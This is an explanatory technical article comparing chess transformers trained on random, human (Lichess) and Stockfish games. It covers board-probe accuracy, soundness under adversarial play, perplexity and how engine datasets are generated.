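# Chess engine data for training game models: how it compares with random and human games

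## What are the three kinds of game data, and how is a model's knowledge of the board measured?

Chess players write their games down as lists of moves. Researchers train neural networks on such lists, and on lists from the simpler board game Othello, to study how much a network can learn about a world it never observes. The networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They receive only the moves, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. A model's *world model* is whatever it has learned internally about the state of the game and its rules. Board games suit this work because a short program can compute the true position after any list of moves, which gives researchers a correct answer to check the model against.

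The lists come from three sources: programs that pick every move at random from the legal ones, people, and chess engines, which are programs built to play well. A model is called *random-trained*, *human-trained* or *engine-trained* according to the source of its games. Like random games, engine games are machine-made and limited in supply only by computing time, but they are also strong, like the games of good players. It isn't obvious in advance which similarity matters more for what a network learns. The direct evidence comes from a single study. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) trained the same network on all three kinds of games.

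### Game records and next-token training

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, wrote each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, so e2e4 moves the piece on e2 to e4. A network reads its input as a series of tokens, the smallest symbols in its vocabulary. In this scheme each square is one token, so most moves take two tokens, and a pawn promotion takes a third for the new piece. Balogh and Jelasity used the same scheme. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, gave his models the ordinary written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. In Othello, a move places a disc on one of 60 tiles and each tile is a token, so a move takes only one.

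Training uses the same *next-token objective* in each case. The network reads the record up to some point and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token, so the penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller.

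In a position from Toshniwal and colleagues, reached after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If White moves that bishop, as in the recorded game, where it went to b5, the next-token objective rewards probability on b5 alone and ignores the other four legal squares. Competent players almost never choose a6, where a black pawn can take the bishop, so their games give a model little evidence for ranking a6 above g2, which is illegal because White's own pawn stands there. Random games contain a6 as often as b5. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also trained models on a *legal-move objective* (which they call the probability distribution objective), which sets the target at one fifth for each of the five squares, whatever the player chose.

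### Stockfish, Elo ratings and annotated positions

Stockfish is a free chess engine that plays far better than any human. It searches through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best score. Scores are usually given in hundredths of a pawn. Users can also set Stockfish to play at weaker levels.

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, a number that players gain by winning and lose by losing. Only differences matter. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, A's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

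$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Karvonen puts the weakest level of Stockfish 16 at about 1300, and the human games in his training data average 1690. His earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, lists the strong Stockfish he used to generate games at 3200. Ratings from different pools of players aren't exactly comparable, but with a gap of 1,500 points, the weaker side still loses practically every game.

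Stockfish can contribute to a dataset in two ways. In an *engine game*, it chooses the moves and so determines which positions come up. An *engine-annotated position* usually comes from a game between people, and Stockfish only labels it, either with the move it rates best or with an *action value*, its estimate of the chance of winning after a given legal move. A finding about one kind of data may not hold for the other, and the two are easy to confuse when both are called "Stockfish data".

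### Where the question came from

The comparison between random and human games goes back to work on Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one small transformer on 20 million random games and another on games from human championships. They then used a small neural network to read the board from each model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while making a prediction. At the best layer, this network misjudged 1.7% of tiles for the random-trained model and 9.4% for the human-trained one. The error was about 25% for an untrained model, so the human-trained model did represent the board, but much less accurately than the random-trained one. The human-trained model's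 top-ranked next move was illegal 5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the random-trained model.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) re-examined the random-trained model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. According to Karvonen, they found that a simpler, linear probe could also recover the board, provided its labels were "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". He adds that the same techniques gave poor results on the human-trained model.

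The gap was wider on a different test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model gives the same set of continuations for two openings that lead to the same board, as it should under the rules. Li and colleagues' random-trained model did well, but the human-trained model failed on most pairs of openings.

The two models differed in the amount of training data as well as in who chose the moves, so their results don't show that random games are better for learning the rules. The human set combined collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games, though later accounts often give the second figure as the size of the whole set. Li and colleagues kept a fifth of the total for validation, which left about 112,000 games for training. The random-trained model was trained on nearly 180 times as many.

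Karvonen suspected that the only problem was a shortage of data. He could test this with chess because people have played billions of recorded games online. His blog post describes two datasets, 5 million games with Stockfish as White and 16 million human games from Lichess, and linear readers recovered the board well from his chess models. So a model can learn to represent the board clearly from human games if there are enough of them. But he had no chess model trained on random games, so his results don't show how human games compare with random ones.

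Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later compared models trained on equal numbers of human and random Othello games. With 20,000 games each, a GPT-2 model's top move was illegal 17.7% of the time after training on human games and 26.8% after training on random ones. Human games also gave the lower error rate in the other six architectures they tried. With 2 million random games the error rate was still 10.4%, while the full human set, with fewer than 133,000 games, reduced it to 5.6%. Only the full random set, with more than 20 million games, reduced it to below 0.1%. These results are decent support for the shortage theory, but each model was tested on games of its own kind, and human games are probably the easier test because strong players keep returning to similar positions and moves.

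### Reading the board from a model's activations

The readers in these experiments are *board probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains after the fact, on a frozen model, to predict what stands on each square. In Karvonen's version for chess, the probe for square *i* at layer *l* is

$$P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l \cdot W_{i,l})$$

$A_l$ is the list of 512 activations that the model produces at layer *l* after reading the moves so far. $W_{i,l}$ is a 512 × 13 matrix of weights for square *i*, and each of the 64 squares has its own matrix. Multiplying $A_l$ by $W_{i,l}$ gives 13 scores, one for each thing the square might hold: six types of white piece, six types of black piece, or nothing. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the probe's answer is the option with the highest probability.

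This measurement works only if the probe is too weak to work out the board by itself. A linear probe meets that condition because the position on a chessboard is not a weighted sum of the moves that led to it. If the probe succeeds, the model has done most of the computing. Probes on untrained networks give the baseline, which is surprisingly high. Karvonen got about 75% of squares right from a network with random weights.

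Part of the reason is that so much of a chessboard is empty. With eight pieces left, a probe that always predicts "empty" is right on 56 of 64 squares, or 87.5%. *Piece accuracy* counts only the squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts to hold one, so the same probe scores zero on that position. Balogh and Jelasity report both figures, and piece accuracy is the one worth comparing.

Two details of their set-up affect any comparison. They probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen found the board clearest in the middle or later layers of his models, before the last. They also trained each probe on games from its own model's training set, so the probe for a random-trained model was trained on random positions and the probe for a human-trained model on human ones. Probe accuracy also does not show whether the model uses the board that the probe finds.

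### Soundness, and why legal moves are not enough

A more direct approach is to check the moves the model plays. The usual measure is the legal-move rate, the share of positions from unseen games in which the model's top choice is legal. A model can score very well on this measure without having learned the rules.

Suppose a model that plays Black has a single habit in the opening, moving its knight from g8 to f6. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 h7h6, White would normally castle or develop another piece, and the knight move would be legal. But White can also play c4f7, taking a pawn with the bishop and giving check. Black then has exactly two legal replies, both with the king, so the knight move is illegal. White's check seldom occurs in good games because it loses a bishop for a pawn. If it occurs in one test position out of 500, the model has a legal-move rate of 99.8%, even though it has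 not learned the rules about check and an opponent who has noticed the habit can beat it every time.

Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the grid, yet its next move is valid in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

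Balogh and Jelasity therefore ask for *soundness*. Write $W(s)$ for the set of legal continuations after a list of moves *s*, and $m(s)$ for the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal list *s* after which some legal continuation exists. One counterexample is enough to refute it. The standard is also lenient in a way, since a model that only ever found one legal move per position, however silly, would pass. Soundness concerns rules and has nothing to do with strength.

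There are too many possible move sequences to check them all, so each model is tested in games against an opponent that tries to cause an invalid prediction. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves, and the model answers as Black with its most probable move. The most effective version of the opponent tries each of its legal moves and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Each test game begins from a *warm-up sequence* of ten opening moves fixed in advance, with 1,000 such sequences per model. The *attack success rate* is the share of test games in which the model makes an invalid prediction.

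The two figures can differ widely. The largest random-trained model with the next-token objective had a legal-move rate of 99.86% on unseen games, but the strongest opponent got an invalid output from it in 97.2% of test games. In about half of those failures, the model announced the end of a game that wasn't over, so the 97.2% figure overstates how often it moved a piece illegally. The warm-up sequences also came from each model's own training data, so random-trained models started from random openings and human-trained models from sensible ones, which may explain part of any difference between them.

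### Placing the engine-trained model between the other two

With scores for all three kinds of model on one measure, it helps to have a single number for where the engine-trained model falls. The *random-to-human scale* gives one. Let R, E and H be the scores of the random-trained, engine-trained and human-trained models:

$$\text{position} = \frac{E - R}{H - R}$$

The random-trained model sits at 0 and the human-trained model at 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that piece accuracy is 60% for the random-trained model, 90% for the human-trained model and 84% for the engine-trained model. The engine-trained model then scores (84 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.8. If its accuracy were 96%, it would score 1.2, beyond the human-trained model, and at 54% it would score −0.2. The same formula works for measures where lower is better, such as attack success.

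The scale is this reference's own and appears in none of the papers. It means little when the two ends are close. With legal-move rates of 99.8% and 99.9% at the ends, an engine-trained model at 99.6% scores −2, even though it is only 0.2 percentage points below the nearer end. The scale also can't separate the effect of playing style from that of the number of games. Balogh and Jelasity's largest sets hold 10 million random games, about 8 million engine games and about 16 million human games, so the human end has an advantage in quantity.

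## How are engine games produced, and how varied are they?

Balogh and Jelasity used a collection of engine games that Karvonen had made and published, so their engine-trained models reflect his choice of opponents and playing strengths. The games contain much more weak play than you would expect from the name "Stockfish data".

### Karvonen's Stockfish games

Stockfish played White at a setting of Elo 3200, normally against another copy of Stockfish set between 1300 and 3200. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen writes that he hoped games by a superhuman player would be better training data than human games.

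But half of the moves are Black's, and Black was usually much weaker. If Black plays at 2250, the middle of the range, the Elo formula predicts that White will score 99.6% of the points. Balogh and Jelasity's attacks have the model play Black, so in those tests an engine-trained model plays the side that usually lost in its training games.

Karvonen says in a comment under the post (as karvonenadam) that in "a small percentage" of games Stockfish played against a program that moves at random. He hoped these games would improve the model's ability. He gives no exact figure, but even 2% would be about 160,000 games, more than the number of human Othello games Li and colleagues had. These games complicate the comparison, because if an engine-trained model copes well with odd positions, the reason may be the random program's moves rather than Stockfish's.

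In the same comment, Karvonen says the model he trained only on Stockfish data scored 100 to 200 Elo points higher in his tests. He measured strength in games against Stockfish, which he concedes may have favoured a model trained on Stockfish's moves.

The 3200 label is also less reliable than it looks. Karvonen notes in his paper that Stockfish's official ratings for its levels come from games with 120 seconds per move. At that pace, the 642 million moves in the collection would take one processor about 2,400 years, so Karvonen must have allowed far less time. Shortening the time weakens the strong levels more than the weak ones. When he matched level 15 against level 9 at 0.01 seconds per move, level 15 scored 65.5% over 5,000 games, which is a lead of about 100 rating points, compared with about 300 in the official ratings. Level 2 kept most of its lead over level 0. Even with so little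 time, Stockfish is probably still far stronger than the average Lichess player, but its upper levels may differ in strength by less than their official ratings do.

The sources disagree on the number of games. Karvonen's post gives 5 million, but Balogh and Jelasity count 7,946,149 even after removing every game longer than 150 moves, and neither source explains the difference. The size of the published file, 4.5 gigabytes, also suggests that there are more than 5 million games. Five million would have to average 900 characters each to fill the file, but Karvonen's human games average just under 400, and the engine games that survived the filter are only about 15% longer than the human ones. Most likely, Karvonen generated more games after he wrote the post, or the post describes an earlier version of the collection.

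Karvonen also published a 50/50 mix of Stockfish games and Lichess games by players rated above 1800. There are no board-probe or soundness results for this mix, because Balogh and Jelasity didn't train a model on it and Karvonen's paper covers only models trained on Lichess games.

### Why an engine repeats itself

An engine picks the same move whenever it gets the same position, settings and amount of search. Because every normal game of chess starts from the same position, two copies of an engine with a fixed amount of search will play the same game over and over, and a network learns no more from a million copies of that game than from one. Encyclopedia.pub describes an extreme case in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose neural network learned from games it played against itself. If Leela may examine only one position per move, two given versions always produce the same result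 from the same starting position. Limiting time instead of search depth adds a little variation, since a busy processor may cut the search off at a slightly different point, but this is a poor basis for a dataset.

The simplest remedy is to vary the starting position. Engine programmers begin each game from a different entry in an *opening book*, which is a collection of opening moves or of the positions they lead to. In the forum thread *Games for Training NNUE*, Christopher Whittington says that, as he understands the general practice, engines play themselves from a large set of openings or from positions reached by several random moves. Some programmers add games of Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank.

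Engines play at their usual strength once the random opening moves are over, and in Karvonen's tests the stronger engine still clearly outscored the weaker one. Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. Level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9 from the normal start, 72.8% after 20 random moves and 67.5% after 40. Karvonen points out that the stronger side always had White, which may matter more in a random position than in the normal one.

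Programmers can also add chance during the game. In the thread *how alphazero gathers data*, started by Shochat, Daniel Shawul describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing itself, does this. Up to move 15, it draws each move at random, with higher odds for moves that its search has explored more. After that, it always plays the best move it has found. The games therefore show strong play from a variety of early positions.

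A cruder method is to make the engine play a random move now and then. The *chess-soft-sf19* dataset, published by avewright, has 915,850 positions from games between two copies of Stockfish 19. The games start from an opening book plus four random legal moves and have a setting of ε = 0.20, which normally means a one-in-five chance of a random move at each turn. Existing positions with new Stockfish labels were meant to make up 80% of the dataset, but the program that fetched them stopped early, and they make up only about 8%. As with Karvonen's set, the dataset's description needs checking against its contents.

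Even varied games contain many nearly identical positions, because one move changes so little. Shawul says that AlphaZero-style training uses only a fraction of the positions in a game, perhaps half, and that recent versions use as few as 12%. In *Generating your own datasets*, a programmer whose training had failed suspected that he had taken too many positions from each game. He also switched off the "repeat" option in his match-running program because he thought it was likely to produce duplicates. JoAnn Peeler replied that she was not yet collecting her own engine's games because she wasn't sure they were varied enough. She used a mixture of grandmaster games and games between other engines.

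Karvonen's description mentions neither an opening book nor random opening moves, so most of the variety in his games must come from Black. At reduced levels, Stockfish chooses partly at random among several good moves instead of always playing the best one, so a weakened Black keeps leading White into new positions. A Black that moves at random does so even more. Games in which both sides were set to 3200 are the most likely to repeat. Balogh and Jelasity found 1,000 different ten-move openings in the set to use as warm-up sequences, but that is weak evidence of variety in a collection of nearly 8 million games.

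### The games behind Stockfish's own network

Engine programmers have used engine-made data on a far larger scale than language-model researchers, because Stockfish contains a neural network. This network, called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), takes the placement of the pieces and returns a score. A move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine recalculates only the affected part of the network and can score millions of positions in one search. The developers' documentation, which a Lichess user quotes in *SF wiki exploration*, describes the older hand-written scoring formula as about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023.

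Each training example for this network is a position with a score and sometimes the result of the game, but not the moves that led to the position. The network never has to work out where the pieces stand or which moves are legal, because ordinary code in the engine does both. Its success therefore shows what kind of variety programmers have found they need when training a network to judge positions well, but not that engine games teach the rules.

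Stockfish's data generator plays the engine against itself and saves positions and evaluations. In the thread *NNUE training set generation*, programmers describe these games as played at a fixed search depth from a random opening book. The Leela project releases its training data under an open licence, and Stockfish's developers began using it in June 2021, on the day Leela Chess Zero published *The importance of open data* (2021). For version 14, they combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Connor McMonigle says in the programmers' thread that Leela supplied the scores for most of them.

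Stockfish has since become more dependent on Leela's data. In the notes for version 17, the Stockfish developers call this data essential. Their training process for version 18 could handle over 100 billion positions of Leela data, and for version 19 they used hundreds of billions and rescored all of them with a strong Leela network.

According to the developers' guide *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, high-quality data such as Leela's work better for retraining a network that began on lower-quality data, such as shallow Stockfish searches, than for training one from zero. The guide doesn't explain why. Shallow games may contain more blunders, so that the network first learns roughly how much losing a rook matters and only has to refine this in the second stage. This is a guess, but it fits the advice in the one academic paper on the subject.

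Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, describe a complete recipe for Chinese chess. They collected 44,000 master games from 2008 to 2024. They then picked random positions from those games and had engines play a further 30,000 games from there. For every position in the combined set, their program tries every legal move and looks at the position that results, including those after moves that no master would consider. It keeps the new position only if it is *quiet*, meaning that no capture or tactic is about to change the score sharply. The side to move must not be in check, and the position must pass two tests:

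$$|E - Q| \le 60 \quad\text{and}\quad |E - N| \le 70$$

*E* is the score of the position as it stands. *Q* is the score after a search that follows captures and other forcing moves until the position settles, and *N* is the score after an ordinary search. All three are in hundredths of a pawn. If a pawn can take a rook on the next move, *E* and *Q* differ by hundreds, and the program discards the position.

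The recipe also calls for at least half of the positions to be within 100 points of equality and at least 40% to be further away. Tan and Watkinson Medina argue that a network trained only on level positions would give up two rooks for nothing and still rate the game as equal, because its training data would include no positions where one side is two rooks down. Such positions are rare in strong players' games, so the recipe has to generate them.

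Their trained network played about 100 Elo points better than the hand-written formula it learned from. This result supports their method as a whole, but they did not compare a varied dataset with a narrow one. The claim about variety rests on their sensible argument and on other programmers' usual practice.

### How predictable are the moves?

For the three datasets in Balogh and Jelasity's study there is an indirect measure of variety, the model's *perplexity* on games it has not trained on. If the test games contain *N* tokens and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came at step *i*, the perplexity is

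$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always split its probability evenly among *k* tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of *k*, so perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices. With the next-token objective, it was 5.76 for the model trained on 10 million random games, 2.38 for the one trained on Stockfish games and 2.16 for the one trained on Lichess games. Each model was tested on 15,000 games.

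Those are choices per token. A move takes about 2.03 tokens on average in these datasets, so the number of choices per move comes from raising each figure to the power 2.03:

$$5.76^{2.03} \approx 35, \qquad 2.38^{2.03} \approx 5.8, \qquad 2.16^{2.03} \approx 4.8$$

The engine games score 0.97 on the random-to-human scale. A network can predict Stockfish's games almost as well as those of ordinary people online, and far better than random games. A player moving at random would choose among 20 legal moves on White's first turn, and usually among more once the pieces are out.

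It would be a mistake to read the gap between 5.8 and 4.8 as proof that engine games are more varied than human ones. The logarithm of the perplexity is the sum of two parts:

$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the real unpredictability of the play, given the moves so far, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the penalty for the difference between the true probabilities *p* and the model's probabilities *q*. The penalty is never negative, so perplexity gives only an upper limit on how varied the play is. For example, if an engine always makes the same move in the same position, its play has no unpredictability, but a network that can't search as deeply will often fail to guess the move, so the network's perplexity will be well above 1.

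Training on fewer games can raise a model's perplexity considerably. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a model on 500,000 high-quality human games from Millionbase. Its perplexity was 3.13 per token, or about 10 choices per move, twice the figure for Lichess. Good players surely don't choose among twice as many moves, so the obvious reason is that the model had far fewer games to learn from. The Stockfish set is also smaller than the Lichess set, with 642 million moves against 1,138 million, which could account for some or all of the difference between 5.8 choices per move for Stockfish and 4.8 for Lichess.

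An average can also combine very different figures for White and Black. If White had 3 effective choices per move and Black had 11, the combined figure would be the square root of 3 × 11, or about 5.7. Karvonen's games may well have a difference like this, with White playing steadily and Black erratically, but Balogh and Jelasity don't report the two colours separately.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how many different positions occur. The moves d2d4 g8f6 c2c4 and c2c4 g8f6 d2d4 lead to the same board, so the two orders both add to the perplexity but add only one final position to the dataset. A thousand games and ten million games by the same players are equally unpredictable per move, though the larger set covers far more of the game. Measuring coverage would require counting the distinct boards in each dataset. Balogh and Jelasity give the numbers of games, moves and tokens, but not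 this count.

### How long the games last and how they end

The three datasets also cover different stages of the game. Balogh and Jelasity count each player's turn as one move, so an average of 97 moves is about 48 turns per player.

| | Random | Stockfish | Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 10 million | 7.9 million | 16.2 million |
| Moves | 969 million | 642 million | 1,138 million |
| Average moves per game | 97 | 81 | 70 |
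| Effective choices per move | 35 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Games that finish by the rules | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The random set contains nearly as many moves as the human set, and the Stockfish set contains clearly the fewest. The average length of the engine games is 0.61 on the random-to-human scale, a little closer to the human end.

The 150-move limit has affected all these figures, and probably those for the random games most. Random players don't try to finish the game, so their games often last hundreds of moves, and the filter keeps only those that happened to end early. Among the Stockfish games, the limit is more likely to have removed long games between evenly matched settings, which would increase the already large share of games in which White easily beat a weak opponent.

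Every random and Stockfish game in the study ends in checkmate, stalemate, repetition or a draw by insufficient material. Most of the human games stop earlier. In 70% of the Lichess games and 94% of those in Millionbase, a player resigned, the players agreed to a draw, or a clock ran out. Balogh and Jelasity note that these games usually stop right after a serious mistake, so they lack the moves that exploit it, which a Stockfish game would include. The Lichess set is so large that it still has about 4.8 million games played to the end.

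The games in this dataset were deliberately played to the end, but other collections of engine games differ. Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers that tests changes to Stockfish, stops a game once the result looks settled. A programmer who offered about 100 million Fishtest positions in *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* (2020) warned that a network trained on them would have no examples of checkmate to learn from. The *stoofvlees data*, which Pascutto described in a 2025 article, include a separate set of games that the engines played to completion. This set is about 4 gigabytes, compared with well over 200 gigabytes for the rest of Pascutto's training data.

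Models trained on Lichess games often fail to recognise when a game is over, but early resignation can't be the main cause, because models trained on Stockfish games do about equally badly. Each training record closes with an end marker, which in most Lichess games follows a position where play could have continued. The Stockfish games were all properly finished. Balogh and Jelasity tested the models on 10,000 games that end in checkmate and 1,000 that end in stalemate. A model passed on a game if it predicted the end marker after the last move and nowhere earlier. With the next-token objective, the random-trained model passed on 68% of the games, the human-trained model on 31% and the engine-trained model on 25%. The study doesn't specify who played the test games, and random ones would favour the random-trained model.

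## Is the board inside an engine-trained model more like a random-trained or a human-trained model's?

By piece accuracy, probes read the board in Balogh and Jelasity's engine-trained model about as well as in their random-trained model, and less well than in their human-trained model. But the engine-trained model had the fewest moves to learn from, and a rough correction for this puts it closer to the human-trained model. Both results depend on the probes, and it is doubtful how much the models rely on the board that these particular probes find.

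### One network and six sets of games

The study uses one network design and six datasets: large sets of random, Stockfish and Lichess games, a set of 500,000 Millionbase games, and two smaller sets of random games, with 500,000 and 2 million. Random and human games can therefore be compared at the same size, 500,000 games, but there is no engine set of that size.

The models use the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers, 768 activations per layer and 86 million weights. Each model went through its dataset three times with the same learning settings. Balogh and Jelasity trained four versions on each dataset, using either the next-token or the legal-move objective, each with and without a board probe attached. They repeated all 24 runs with LLaMA, a newer design. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for GPT-2 models trained with the next-token objective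 and no attached probe.

Each model made three passes through its dataset, but the datasets differed in size, so the models received different amounts of training. The training program adjusted the weights after every four batches of 128. If each batch held 128 games, the Lichess model received about 95,000 adjustments, the largest random-trained model 59,000, and the engine-trained Stockfish model the fewest, at 47,000.

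The probes label pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen used "mine" and "yours". This choice may affect the three datasets differently. White is usually the stronger side in the Stockfish games, so distinguishing the colours has an extra benefit for an engine-trained model. That could make its board easier to read with white and black labels, though this is speculation.

### Why the two accuracy figures disagree

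Balogh and Jelasity tested each probe on 15,000 games that neither the model nor the probe had met in training.

| Training games | Moves (millions) | Square accuracy | Piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 48 | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| Random, 2 million | 194 | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| Random, 10 million | 969 | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 37 | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 642 | 96.4% | 88.6% |
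| Lichess, 16 million | 1,138 | 97.0% | 91.8% |

With the largest training set of each kind, the engine-trained model scores 0.60 on the random-to-human scale by square accuracy, which is a little closer to the human-trained model. By piece accuracy it scores 0.12, almost level with the random-trained model.

The reason is that the Stockfish games have emptier boards. A probe can only be wrong on a square that holds a piece or that it predicts to hold one. On every other square, "empty" is both the prediction and the truth. The two measures therefore count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals. If *a* is the square accuracy, *p* the piece accuracy and *n* the number of squares that count towards piece accuracy, then

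$$64(1-a) = n(1-p)$$

For the random games, the left side is 64 × 0.0446, or about 2.9 mistakes per board, and dividing by 0.1188 gives *n* ≈ 24. The result is also about 24 for the Lichess games, but only 20 for the Stockfish games. These values are rough because *a* and *p* are averages over many positions, but the gap is large enough to explain the disagreement. If the Stockfish games had 24 squares in play and piece accuracy stayed the same, the engine-trained model's square accuracy would have been about 95.7%, close to the random-trained model's 95.5%.

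You would expect emptier boards in games that are played to the end and in which White usually wins a lot of material. Most Lichess games stop with many pieces still on the board, and random players take pieces only by chance.

Piece accuracy is still the better of the two measures, but it is also biased. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes become worse at placing pieces as a game goes on. Random and engine games last longer than human ones, so their averages include more of these late positions. Balogh and Jelasity also tried giving mistakes on occupied squares between 2 and 20 times as much weight when training the probes. This slightly raised piece accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, so the way they trained the probes doesn't fully explain the poorer results in late positions.

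Each probe was also run only on the kind of game its model was trained on. In human games, the white king very often stands on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, because players castle there. A probe can get these squares right by predicting the usual pieces, even if the model tracks the board poorly. Random games have far fewer such patterns. Probing an untrained network would show how much of a score comes from these patterns, but Balogh and Jelasity's tables don't include this baseline. A fairer test would run every model on the same mixture of games.

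### Allowing for the amount of data

Across the three random sets, piece accuracy rises with the number of moves. A line through the results for the two larger sets gives about 86% at 642 million moves, the size of the Stockfish set. The engine-trained model reached 88.6%, so models seem to learn a little more about the board per move from Stockfish games than from random ones.

Human games provide only two data points, Millionbase and Lichess. The two sets come from different kinds of players, and one has 30 times as many moves as the other. A line between the two points gives 89% or 90% at 642 million moves.

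On these estimates, the engine-trained model moves from 0.12 on the scale to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The higher figure comes from drawing straight lines between piece accuracy and the logarithm of the number of moves:

$$\frac{88.6 - 85.7}{89.0 - 85.7} \approx 0.9$$

The lower figure assumes that the error rate falls by a constant percentage each time the data doubles. With either figure, the engine-trained model is closer to the human-trained model than to the random-trained one. I wouldn't claim more than that, because the random-trained and human-trained scores are only three or four percentage points apart and each score comes from one training run.

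With 500,000 training games each, piece accuracy was 60.1% for the random-trained model and 74.7% for the human-trained one, although the human set has about a fifth fewer moves. By the same kind of straight-line estimate, it would take about 1.5 million random games to match the accuracy from 500,000 human ones. Li and colleagues found the opposite order in Othello, where the random set was far larger. Yuan and Søgaard compared equal numbers of Othello games and, as here, found higher accuracy with human games.

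Although the human-trained model had higher piece accuracy, its top moves on unseen games were legal about as often as the random-trained model's (96.4% versus 96.3%). Part of the gap in piece accuracy may therefore come from human positions being easier to guess.

The last layer can encode the whole board, whatever the source of the games. When Balogh and Jelasity attached the probe during training, so that weight updates also made the board easier to read, piece accuracy rose above 99.9% for all three large datasets. The gap between 88% and 92% therefore reflects how much of the board next-token training leaves in the last layer. The attached probe made almost no difference to how well the models withstood attacks, so it is unclear whether they use this board at all.

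### Do the models use the board that the probe finds?

Balogh and Jelasity think that most of their models don't. Their first argument compares two gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, here one for each of the 768 activations in the last layer, that gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. They calculated one gradient for the next-token loss, $g_{NT}$, and another for the probe's loss, $g_B$. They then measured the cosine distance between the two:

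$$d = 1 - \frac{g_{NT} \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_{NT} \rVert \, \lVert g_B \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If the model used the board in the last layer to choose its moves, you might expect a change that damages the board to damage the choice of move too, and the distance would be well below 1. Over 10,000 games from each training set, the average was 0.989 for the random-trained model, 0.978 for the engine-trained one and 0.966 for the human-trained one. The engine-trained model is about halfway between the other two, but all three distances are so close to 1 that the order matters little.

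An average near 1 is imperfect evidence because the cosine can be positive or negative, so large overlaps in opposite directions could cancel out. The test also covers only the last layer. A model could use the board in an earlier layer to work out which moves are possible, and by the last layer the choice might no longer depend on the board.

The second argument is based on illegal moves. One of the study's opponents chooses whichever legal move makes the probe's board most inaccurate. When the model then played an illegal move, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether it would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board. The move would have been legal in 14% of cases for the random-trained model, 18% for the engine-trained one and 19% for the human-trained one. (One sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but the argument only makes sense on this reading.) So in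 more than four cases out of five, the model played an illegal move even though the probe's board was accurate enough to rule it out.

This is good evidence that errors in the probe's board don't cause most of the illegal moves. It is weaker evidence about the board in general, because a model can represent the position correctly and still make an illegal move, for example by moving a piece that shields its king from check.

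### Comparing sets of legal moves

The third argument compares three sets of moves in each position. The first is *W*, the moves that are really legal. The second is $W_B$, the moves that would be legal on the probe's board. The third is $W_M$, the moves to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%. The measure of agreement is the number of moves that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either:

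$$\mathrm{IoU}(W, W_M) = \frac{|W \cap W_M|}{|W \cup W_M|}$$

Balogh and Jelasity plot the results as curves without giving exact values. The random-trained models' moves agree with the rules better than those of models trained on good games (both engine and human). For every dataset, the probe's board and the model's moves differ clearly in how well they agree with the rules. The difference is most striking in next-token models with an attached probe, where the probe gives almost exactly the right legal moves but the model's own probabilities do not.

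On this measure the engine-trained model resembles the human-trained one, but the 1% threshold makes that almost inevitable. The measure can't distinguish a move that has a low probability because it is illegal from one that has a low probability because it is bad. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. A perfect model of random play gives each of them 3.3%, so all 30 pass the threshold and the agreement is 1. A perfect model of strong play might give nearly all its probability to eight sensible moves and less than 1% to each of the other 22. Its agreement would be 8/30, or 0.27, even if it represented the legal moves perfectly. The engine games have about 6 effective choices per move and the Lichess games about 5, so the threshold lowers both models' agreement in this way.

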